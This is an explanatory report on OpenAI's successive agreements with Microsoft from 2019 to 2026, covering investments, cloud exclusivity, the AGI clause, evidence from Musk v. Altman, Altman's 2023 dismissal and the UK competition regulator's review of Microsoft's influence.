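# OpenAI's announcements of its Microsoft partnership, 2019 to 2025

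## What did OpenAI announce, and when?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft has been its main corporate backer since July 2019. Under a series of agreements, Microsoft supplied money and computing power and received rights to use and sell what OpenAI built. OpenAI announced these agreements in short posts on its website. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026.

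OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its founding post of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion. They included the co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money over the next few years.

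Computing soon cost more than OpenAI had planned for. It had no data centres of its own, so in its early years it looked for cheap computing to rent. GeekWire reconstructed that search in January 2026 from exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders. Amazon first supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Altman negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved most of its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A year later OpenAI asked for far more, to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game *Dota 2*. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, so OpenAI went to Google. Fortune (2019) noted that rival labs inside large companies didn't have this problem, because many of their parent companies ran clouds and did not charge them market rates. Musk, the biggest initial donor, had also cut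 back his funding when he left the board in early 2018.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and said its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from AGI. It also warned that it would need "substantial resources". On 11 March 2019 it announced that it had set up a capped-profit company to obtain them (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board would control the company. OpenAI expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and wrote that no existing legal form struck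 the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

### The exclusive years, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft became by far the largest investor in the new company. On 22 July OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would be its exclusive cloud provider, and that the two would build new supercomputing technology on Azure. OpenAI wrote that building a product to cover its costs would mean "changing our focus", so it intended instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. The term "pre-AGI" was a hint of what later became known as the AGI clause, the contract terms under which some of Microsoft's rights would end or change once AGI was reached. In its own release, Microsoft (2019) described the same arrangement as covering "new AI technologies", without the qualifier "pre-AGI". Neither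 company mentioned that the deal also included an option for a second billion dollars, which GeekWire later reported.

On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3, then its most powerful commercial language model, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. It named no price, and stressed that outside developers would keep their access through the API, which lets their programs send text to the model and get text back. The word "exclusive" does not appear in OpenAI's post, but Microsoft (2020) titled its own post that day *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3 language model*. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft alone received the model itself and everyone else could only query it. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's post would not have known that the licence shut out other companies. That month, Musk responded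 to reports of the exclusive licence by tweeting that it seemed "like the opposite of open".

In March 2021 the companies closed a second investment, of up to $2 billion according to GeekWire, but neither disclosed it until January 2023. Both then mentioned it only in a reference to "previous investments in 2019 and 2021", without giving the amount.

Those January posts were about a third, much larger investment, made eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. On 23 January OpenAI (2023) called it "multi-year, multi-billion dollar", but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, in its companion post, gave a figure. GeekWire puts the sum at $10 billion. If Microsoft paid the 2021 commitment in full, the three investments come to $13 billion, which matches the total for 2019 to 2023 in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

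OpenAI now said that Azure would be the exclusive cloud provider for all of its workloads, across research, products and the API. The commercial arrangement had expanded well beyond the tentative licence of 2019. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to business customers through its own Azure OpenAI Service, and it wrote that the agreement let each company "independently commercialize" the resulting technology. The companies did not say how long the licence would last or how they would divide the income.

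### The exclusivity comes apart, 2025 and 2026

Azure stopped being OpenAI's sole cloud provider on 21 January 2025, a change that Microsoft made public. The same day, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank jointly published *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX were to supply the initial equity. Microsoft was only a technology partner. OpenAI wrote that it would keep increasing its use of Azure, but did not mention the change to Azure's exclusivity.

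Microsoft (2025) reported that it had given up exclusivity on new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply capacity before buying it elsewhere. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's building additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Three other terms would stay in force until the contract ended in 2030: Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property in products such as its assistant Copilot, the API remained exclusive to Azure, and each company paid the other a share of certain revenue. Microsoft described the revenue share as an existing arrangement, but OpenAI had not mentioned one in its announcements of 2019, 2020 or 2023.

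By then OpenAI wanted to replace the capped-profit company with an ordinary share-issuing one, and it needed Microsoft's consent. On 11 September OpenAI (2025) published a three-sentence joint statement with Microsoft announcing a non-binding memorandum of understanding. The statement contained no terms, but GeekWire found that the memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave the parties 45 days to finish the deal.

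The definitive agreement followed on 28 October, and OpenAI (2025) gave much more detail than before. Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI valued that stake at about $135 billion. It also gave end dates for Microsoft's licence for the first time. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, and its rights to Research IP, the confidential methods used to develop the models, would lapse in 2030 at the latest.

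The cloud terms loosened again. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies had to stay on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services.

On 27 February OpenAI (2026) announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to assure readers that none of this changed the October terms. The companies said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. They added that the revenue share had always covered income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, a detail missing from the October announcement.

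These assurances held for two months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud. The products would still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft both could not and chose not to support the necessary capabilities. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI would continue paying one to Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, but did not disclose the percentage or the cap.

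The main terms, with the later-reported sums marked as such, were:

| Date | Money | Cloud | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2019 | $1 billion | Azure exclusive | Intention to license some pre-AGI technologies; Microsoft preferred partner |
| 22 September 2020 | No sum given | No change announced | GPT-3, for Microsoft's own products; "exclusive" only in Microsoft's post |
| March 2021 (no announcement) | Up to $2 billion, reported later | None announced | None announced |
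| 23 January 2023 | "Multi-billion"; reported as $10 billion | Azure exclusive for all workloads | Each company may commercialize independently |
| 21 January 2025 | No new Microsoft investment announced | Right of first refusal on new capacity; API exclusive to Azure | Use of OpenAI's intellectual property continues, under a contract to 2030 |
| 11 September 2025 | None given | None given | None given (non-binding memorandum) |
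| 28 October 2025 | Stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion | Right of first refusal ends; $250 billion of Azure purchases; API exclusive to Azure | Exclusive; models and products to 2032 |
| 27 February 2026 | Revenue share unchanged | Azure exclusive for stateless APIs | Exclusive, unchanged |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI's revenue share payments capped, to 2030; Microsoft's end | Any cloud; Azure first | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

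### *Musk v. Altman* and its exhibits

Several of the facts missing from the announcements are public because of Musk's lawsuit. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, over its shift toward profit, and he accused Microsoft of aiding them with its investments. Gulf News (2026) listed his main claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that the founders had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business that made them rich. According to Bloomberg, Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the 2025 conversion undone.

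The defendants denied all of it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, had taken part in talks about a for-profit subsidiary, and was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

Musk's case against OpenAI ended on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. A nine-member advisory jury, whose findings did not bind the judge, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the timing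 questions on the verdict form and did not rule on the allegations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. All three dates fall between the undisclosed investment of March 2021 and the announcement of January 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the $10 billion investment was the point where OpenAI abandoned its commitments to openness and safety, but it came after all three dates, too late to be the harm that the jury had in mind.

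The exhibits are still useful after the verdict. They include emails between executives, internal memos, slide decks and sworn depositions, so readers can compare what OpenAI announced with what the two companies agreed and discussed in private. However, GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents, many of them released in January 2026, described the latest batch as a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims. Some figures are blacked out, including the cost that led Microsoft to turn OpenAI down in 2017. Microsoft declined to comment on the documents, and OpenAI disputed Musk's account of its origins, writing that he had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure was necessary. A contract term or a dated email is good evidence of what the parties agreed or what one executive wrote that day, but weaker evidence of what either company believed overall, since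 Musk's lawyers had no reason to file emails that weakened his case.

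## What would happen to Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached?

Until October 2025, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The agreement announced that month extended the licence to AGI, but Microsoft would still lose some other rights once AGI was reached. OpenAI appears to have dropped most of those conditions in April 2026. All these terms depended on what counted as AGI and who decided, and OpenAI gave different answers in different years.

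### What counted as AGI, 2019 to 2023

When it announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, OpenAI described an AGI as a system able to master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and to master more fields than any one human. Brockman, who wrote the post, compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The Charter, published a year earlier, instead defines an AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might know every science as well as the leading experts but be a poor lawyer or site manager, or it might do most jobs better than people but never match Turing at mathematics.

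The companies' 2019 contract used the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word. The contract became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, as the technology news site The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's public post in July 2019 therefore described AGI differently from the contract it had signed. OpenAI also didn't say in the post that reaching AGI would affect Microsoft's rights, and only hinted at it with the phrase "pre-AGI technologies".

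Even the contract's definition is hard to apply. The companies would have had to agree on which work counts as economically valuable, whether that includes physical labour, and how large a share is "most". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, similarly complained that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something "a little more concrete". The trial did not clarify the definition either. The Information reported in May 2026 that AGI had been ever-present in the courtroom but had not been discussed directly. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

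When OpenAI announced Microsoft's third and largest investment in January 2023, it no longer even hinted at what would happen to Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached. The announcement does not contain the term AGI, and OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that "advanced AI benefits all of humanity", where the Charter refers to AGI.

OpenAI explained the limit five months later, on a web page about its structure. Gizmodo dated the page to June 2023 and was one of several outlets that reported on it that November. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI", and repeated the Charter's definition. It added that such a system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* (2023). This was OpenAI's clearest public statement of the AGI clause, and it did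 not appear in the investment announcements.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI wrote that the licences "only apply to pre-AGI technology", which implies that Microsoft would keep its rights to older models and get none to the AGI system. GeekWire, drawing on the court filings, reported that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms would also end when the board announced AGI. Willison likewise described Microsoft's rights as becoming "null and void". If only the AGI system fell outside the licence, as OpenAI's wording suggests, Microsoft could go on selling the older models through Azure and using them in Copilot, but if the licence itself ended, it would have to withdraw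 them.

### The $100 billion test and the 2025 dispute

The 2023 agreement added a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. It said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents. Later reporting called this test "sufficient AGI".

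The test concerned the profits OpenAI's systems were able to generate, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the $100 billion first. Someone would have had to forecast those profits, and the forecast would have depended on prices, competitors and computing costs as well as the systems' abilities. By comparison, GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue, before any costs, at a little over $20 billion. The threshold came from the caps on investors' returns, so it marked the point at which OpenAI could pay its early backers in full. It had no direct connection to the Charter's comparison with human workers.

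Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract contained two separate tests. OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company had reached AGI as the Charter defined it, but a claim to have reached sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's approval. This is hard to reconcile with The Information's account, in which AGI would arrive "only" when the profit condition was met. TechRepublic still described the board's power as in force in September 2025, and GeekWire also read the court filings as giving the board the decision. It therefore seems more likely that the 2023 agreement added the profit test without removing the board's power. The Information noted in 2024 that the companies had not disclosed the agreement, so this conclusion relies on press reports.

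The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in how progress was measured. In July 2024 OpenAI told staff about a five-level scale: conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Executives placed OpenAI at the first level and close to the second. Sharon Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the list did not include AGI, which OpenAI might claim at level four, level five, or later. She suggested that the vagueness could be deliberate, because it would let OpenAI suddenly announce AGI and so escape its commercial terms with Microsoft. The year before, Google DeepMind researchers had published a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman" that had no level for doing an organization's work.

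Wired also reported in June 2025 on an unreleased internal OpenAI paper that set out levels of AI capability. According to Wired's sources, the paper's specific claims about future systems could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. By then Microsoft was pressing to remove the clause. According to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (2025), OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI as early as possible, to regain control of its intellectual property, while Microsoft had an incentive to make that harder. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it could lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not convert its for-profit arm by the end of the year.

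### The October 2025 terms

Under the agreement of 28 October, OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone. It would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. GeekWire wrote, slightly inaccurately, that the panel itself would now make the declaration. As OpenAI described the process, OpenAI had to declare AGI first, so it could delay verification by not doing so. OpenAI did not say who would be on the panel, who would choose them, how they would define AGI, what evidence they would need, or what would happen if they disagreed.

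The most important change was to Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI had told the public that Microsoft's licences excluded any AGI system. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft's licence to models and products through 2032 would now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not describe the guardrails.

Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure remained the exclusive cloud for the API, until AGI. After that, OpenAI could license its models to Microsoft's competitors and offer the API on their clouds. Microsoft could keep using and selling the models, but it might have to cut its prices to compete.

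Microsoft's rights to Research IP, OpenAI's term for certain confidential methods, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The term excluded model architecture, weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and intellectual property related to data centres, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those. But it included models intended only for research or for use inside OpenAI. If OpenAI built an AGI and kept it for its own staff, Microsoft's rights to that system would therefore seem to end when the panel verified it, even though Microsoft's licence covered post-AGI models through 2032. The licence to AGI was worth most if OpenAI released the AGI as a product.

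The revenue share would also last until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (2025) put Microsoft's reported share at roughly 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, it would come to more than $4 billion. OpenAI therefore still had a strong financial reason to seek verification early, even though doing so could no longer keep AGI from Microsoft.

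Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft could "now" do this, which implies that earlier terms had prevented it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, or limits on the amount of computing. OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, but gave no number. The thresholds depended on OpenAI's declaration, while Research IP and the revenue share depended on the panel's verification. Between the two events, Microsoft could apparently have trained models of any size with OpenAI's methods and still collected its share of revenue.

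The current version of *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, describes the company after the restructuring and no longer contains the sentences about the board's decision and Microsoft's exclusion from AGI.

### Did the clause end in April 2026?

On 27 February 2026, in their joint statement about OpenAI's new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but did not state the definition. Two months later OpenAI announced the amended agreement without mentioning AGI, the expert panel or Research IP. The only trace of the subject was in the revenue share term, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

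Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, with the caveat "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) also inferred that the condition was gone. They are clearly right about the revenue share, because verifying AGI can't stop payments that continue regardless of technical progress.

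The words do not apply to the other terms. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive in April whether or not AGI existed, so AGI could no longer end its exclusivity. OpenAI could also sell all its products on any cloud, so AGI could no longer end Azure's hold on the API either. Microsoft's access to models and products had stopped depending on AGI in October. The remaining conditions concern Research IP and the compute thresholds. The companies could have kept both, along with the panel, without mentioning them in a five-point summary. The AGI clause has lost its main commercial effects, but it may still apply to OpenAI's research methods.

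### If OpenAI declared AGI in mid-2028

Suppose that OpenAI declares in mid-2028 that a model it is about to release is AGI, and that each version of the agreement had stayed in force until then. Microsoft's position would be:

| Terms | Microsoft would keep | Microsoft would lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Licence to pre-AGI technology | Any right to the AGI system | Contract for the definition of AGI; OpenAI's 2019 and 2023 wording for the effect |
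| 2023, declaration by the board | Probably its licence to older models | The AGI system and, according to GeekWire, future models | OpenAI's 2023 wording; reporting on court filings |
| 2023, sufficient AGI | Its existing rights, unless it agreed that the profit test was met | Rights to AGI, if it agreed | Reporting only |
| October 2025, panel verifies | Models and products through 2032, including the AGI | Exclusivity, Research IP, further revenue share | OpenAI's post |
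| October 2025, panel does not verify | All of the above; Research IP through 2030 | Apparently nothing, except the compute thresholds on its own models | Inference from OpenAI's post |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032; revenue share through 2030, up to the cap | Nothing announced; Research IP unclear | OpenAI's post |

Under the 2019 and 2023 terms, the board's declaration of AGI could have denied Microsoft rights to the most valuable system OpenAI had built. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could sell that system to its own customers for at least four more years. If the panel took a year to decide, Microsoft would also keep its rights to Research IP until mid-2029, only 18 months before they were due to end anyway.

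Whether the April 2026 terms are better for OpenAI depends on when, if ever, the panel would have verified AGI. With a quick verification in 2028, the October terms would have ended the revenue share more than two years earlier than the April terms do. If the panel never verified AGI, the October announcement gave no date on which the share would end. OpenAI gave up the chance of an early end in return for a fixed end date and a cap on what it pays. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, but a panel's decision can no longer stop its income. Microsoft's shareholding is unaffected in either case, since OpenAI has announced no term that ties it to AGI.

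### Protection for the mission, or bargaining power?

OpenAI presented the AGI clause as part of a structure meant to protect its mission. Investors could profit from technology developed before AGI, but the nonprofit would control AGI and could decide how to use it for everyone's benefit. In a 2023 hypothetical that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, sending its investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going on to solve humanity's problems.

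In April 2025, Not For Private Gain published *An Open Letter* urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make OpenAI explain how its restructuring plans would advance the safe development of AGI for humanity's benefit. The litigator Tyler Whitmer argued in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI* that the public had suffered a "poignant loss" when the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI, though he also thought the attorneys general had won major concessions on safety and oversight. He was criticising the restructuring as a whole, but excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence had been one way the nonprofit held that control.

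The clause also gave OpenAI something to bargain with. As long as its board could declare AGI, Microsoft's rights to future models were uncertain, and OpenAI could offer to remove that uncertainty in exchange for something it wanted. The Verge's account of 2025 supports this reading. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft obtained the expert panel and access to AGI in the agreement that followed.

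Each reading fits part of the record. The 2019 contract used the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's statement of principles, as one would expect if the companies wrote the clause to serve those principles. Sufficient AGI is much harder to explain that way. Its threshold was set by investors' maximum profits and required approval from Microsoft, the largest investor, so it protected Microsoft's return and had little to do with whether AGI would be safe or widely shared. By October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to license AGI to Microsoft, so whatever protection the exclusion had offered ended before anyone used it. That protection had depended on a board willing to declare AGI even though doing so went against Microsoft's interests.

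## Did the nonprofit control OpenAI, as the announcements said?

Formally, the nonprofit has controlled OpenAI throughout. But from 2019 it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, merge or dissolve the for-profit arm, a condition OpenAI did not announce. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 but had to take him back within days, partly because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has owned about a quarter of the business and appointed all its directors, nearly all of them from its own board.

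OpenAI wrote very little about the nonprofit when it announced its agreements with Microsoft. The July 2019 post does not mention it. In January 2023, OpenAI wrote that it "is governed by the OpenAI non-profit", and that this structure let it raise capital without sacrificing its beliefs about safety and sharing the benefits of AI. The October 2025 announcement mentions the nonprofit, by then renamed the OpenAI Foundation, only in a list of owners that also includes employees and investors.

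In a separate post that day, *Built to benefit everyone*, the chair of OpenAI's board wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor, 2025). On its page *Our structure*, OpenAI extends this claim back to 2019, writing that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit".

### Who could decide what, 2019 to 2023

Britain's competition regulator, which obtained internal documents from both companies, gives the best outside account of the contracts. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2023 agreement put OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, in charge of the for-profit arm's strategy and daily management. Microsoft could not appoint a director to the for-profit arm, OpenAI GP LLC or the nonprofit. OpenAI's January 2023 wording therefore accurately described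 who ran the company.

The Competition and Markets Authority disclosed in a footnote that the 2019 and 2021 agreements had entitled Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did so, and the companies left the right out of the 2023 agreement. One director could not have controlled the board, but could have voted and followed its deliberations.

The investors' approval rights over Major Decisions mattered more. GeekWire found these rights in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. They covered changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each Major Decision needed approval from limited partners, the investors in the for-profit arm, who had together contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed $1 billion, 85% of the total, so no Major Decision could pass without its approval.

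In the week of the 2019 announcement, Brockman told Fortune that Microsoft "owns a significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit. This is consistent with the 85% figure if the nonprofit and employees also held interests in the company, because that figure measured only the limited partners' contributions. But someone who heard that Microsoft was a minority owner would be unlikely to guess that it had a veto.

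The regulator described Microsoft's rights under the 2023 agreement as mostly "typical financial investor protections". Investors do often want a say before a company they have funded is sold or closed, and Microsoft could not use a veto to make OpenAI build or release anything. But OpenAI had made promises that an ordinary company does not make. In its Charter, it pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

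The nonprofit could probably have kept part of that pledge without Microsoft's approval, by halting its own training runs and lending its researchers to the other project. It would have needed approval to merge the two organizations or dissolve OpenAI, and Microsoft had a large commercial interest in refusing. By 2023 Microsoft's exclusive licence might also have prevented OpenAI from handing its models to another developer. Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later left to co-found the rival company Anthropic, thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal.

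When Musk criticized the GPT-3 licence in September 2020, he also wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The next month, participants in a Microsoft meeting discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to notes cited in a court order. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told colleagues that they needed to think about Musk's perspective.

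The nonprofit's board also had trouble supervising OpenAI's own managers. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

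### The dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

A year later the board tried to use its authority. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman from the board. They did not consult Microsoft. Mira Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

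Up to this point, control worked as OpenAI had described it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and had no vote on who ran the company, but it could offer the staff jobs. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to file as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring OpenAI's team, and matching their pay and the shares they stood to lose, would cost roughly $25 billion.

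On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Scott confirmed on Tuesday morning that Microsoft would take anyone who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that Toner and McCauley would leave the board.

At the trial in May 2026, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus for us". *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her explanation that the offer made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The board could still legally have refused, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any employees left.

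Microsoft's executives also gave their opinions on who should join the new board. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No". Scott's answer on another candidate was "strong no", then "Strong strong no". The published messages conceal the names of people who did not get a seat. The people Nadella and Scott rejected in the messages are among those whose names are concealed, so none of them joined the board.

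GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", but the Competition and Markets Authority had concluded from the companies' internal documents that Microsoft's role was "not decisive". It found that the outgoing board, having agreed in principle to Altman's return, consulted Microsoft only through Altman. The messages partly support the Authority's conclusion. Smith objected to the economist Larry Summers as "too risky", but Altman said he would accept him, and Summers joined Bret Taylor and D'Angelo on the new board. Microsoft seems to have been able to keep some people off the board but not to choose its members alone, although Altman was asking OpenAI's largest investor to approve the people who would supervise him as chief executive.

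According to Luciano-Adams, Nadella acknowledged in his testimony that he had vetoed some board candidates and approved others. He had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he thought the problem was the board's lack of experience, not safety. He called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees to stop recruiters from hiring them away. In his earlier deposition, he said hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to a competitor. Taylor, who became chair, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

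Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board that December and gave up the position in July 2024. The board meanwhile added independent directors. By January 2025 it had ten members, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them.

### Did Microsoft control OpenAI? The UK decision

The events of November 2023 led the UK's Competition and Markets Authority to open an investigation on 8 December. It examined whether Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed that Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI to count as a merger. UK law distinguishes three levels of control, and a move to a higher level can count as a merger. A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it owns a controlling interest.

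Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This is the lowest of the three levels of control in UK merger law. OpenAI at first told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft did not have even material influence. By September 2024, as it prepared to restructure, OpenAI was instead giving examples of how Microsoft used its position. On 5 March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not de facto control, so there was no merger for it to review.

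The authority concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's dismissal and return. The board's reasons for removing him had nothing to do with Microsoft. He might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's own executives and employees had organized the petition.

The authority also found signs of both Microsoft's influence and OpenAI's independence in ordinary business. In early 2023 OpenAI went to Microsoft to discuss a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and it did not go ahead. Yet OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and, as Microsoft pointed out, sold ChatGPT Enterprise to Microsoft's business customers. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft another way to exert influence, by allowing it to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI over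 three years. Nadella acknowledged at trial that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee, Luciano-Adams reported.

The decision only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It is good evidence that Microsoft did not run OpenAI, because the authority saw confidential contracts and messages and had the power to demand them. But the authority was asking about commercial policy under merger law, not whether the nonprofit's directors could put the mission first. It also judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after Microsoft had given up some of its exclusivity. It cut many commercially confidential passages from the published version, including much of the evidence on how Microsoft applied pressure.

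### The 2025 recapitalization

Microsoft's veto became most valuable when OpenAI wanted to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Asked in a deposition about Microsoft's powers, Michael Wetter, who worked on corporate deals there, said it had "zero voting rights" and "no role". But he also confirmed that Major Decisions included such a conversion. Both statements can be true if he meant that Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. Microsoft could block a conversion, though it could not make the directors propose one.

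SoftBank's funding had a year-end deadline, which left OpenAI little time to negotiate. OpenAI told the UK authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. The authority replied in a footnote that Microsoft's right was a kind of investor protection, but that the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence".

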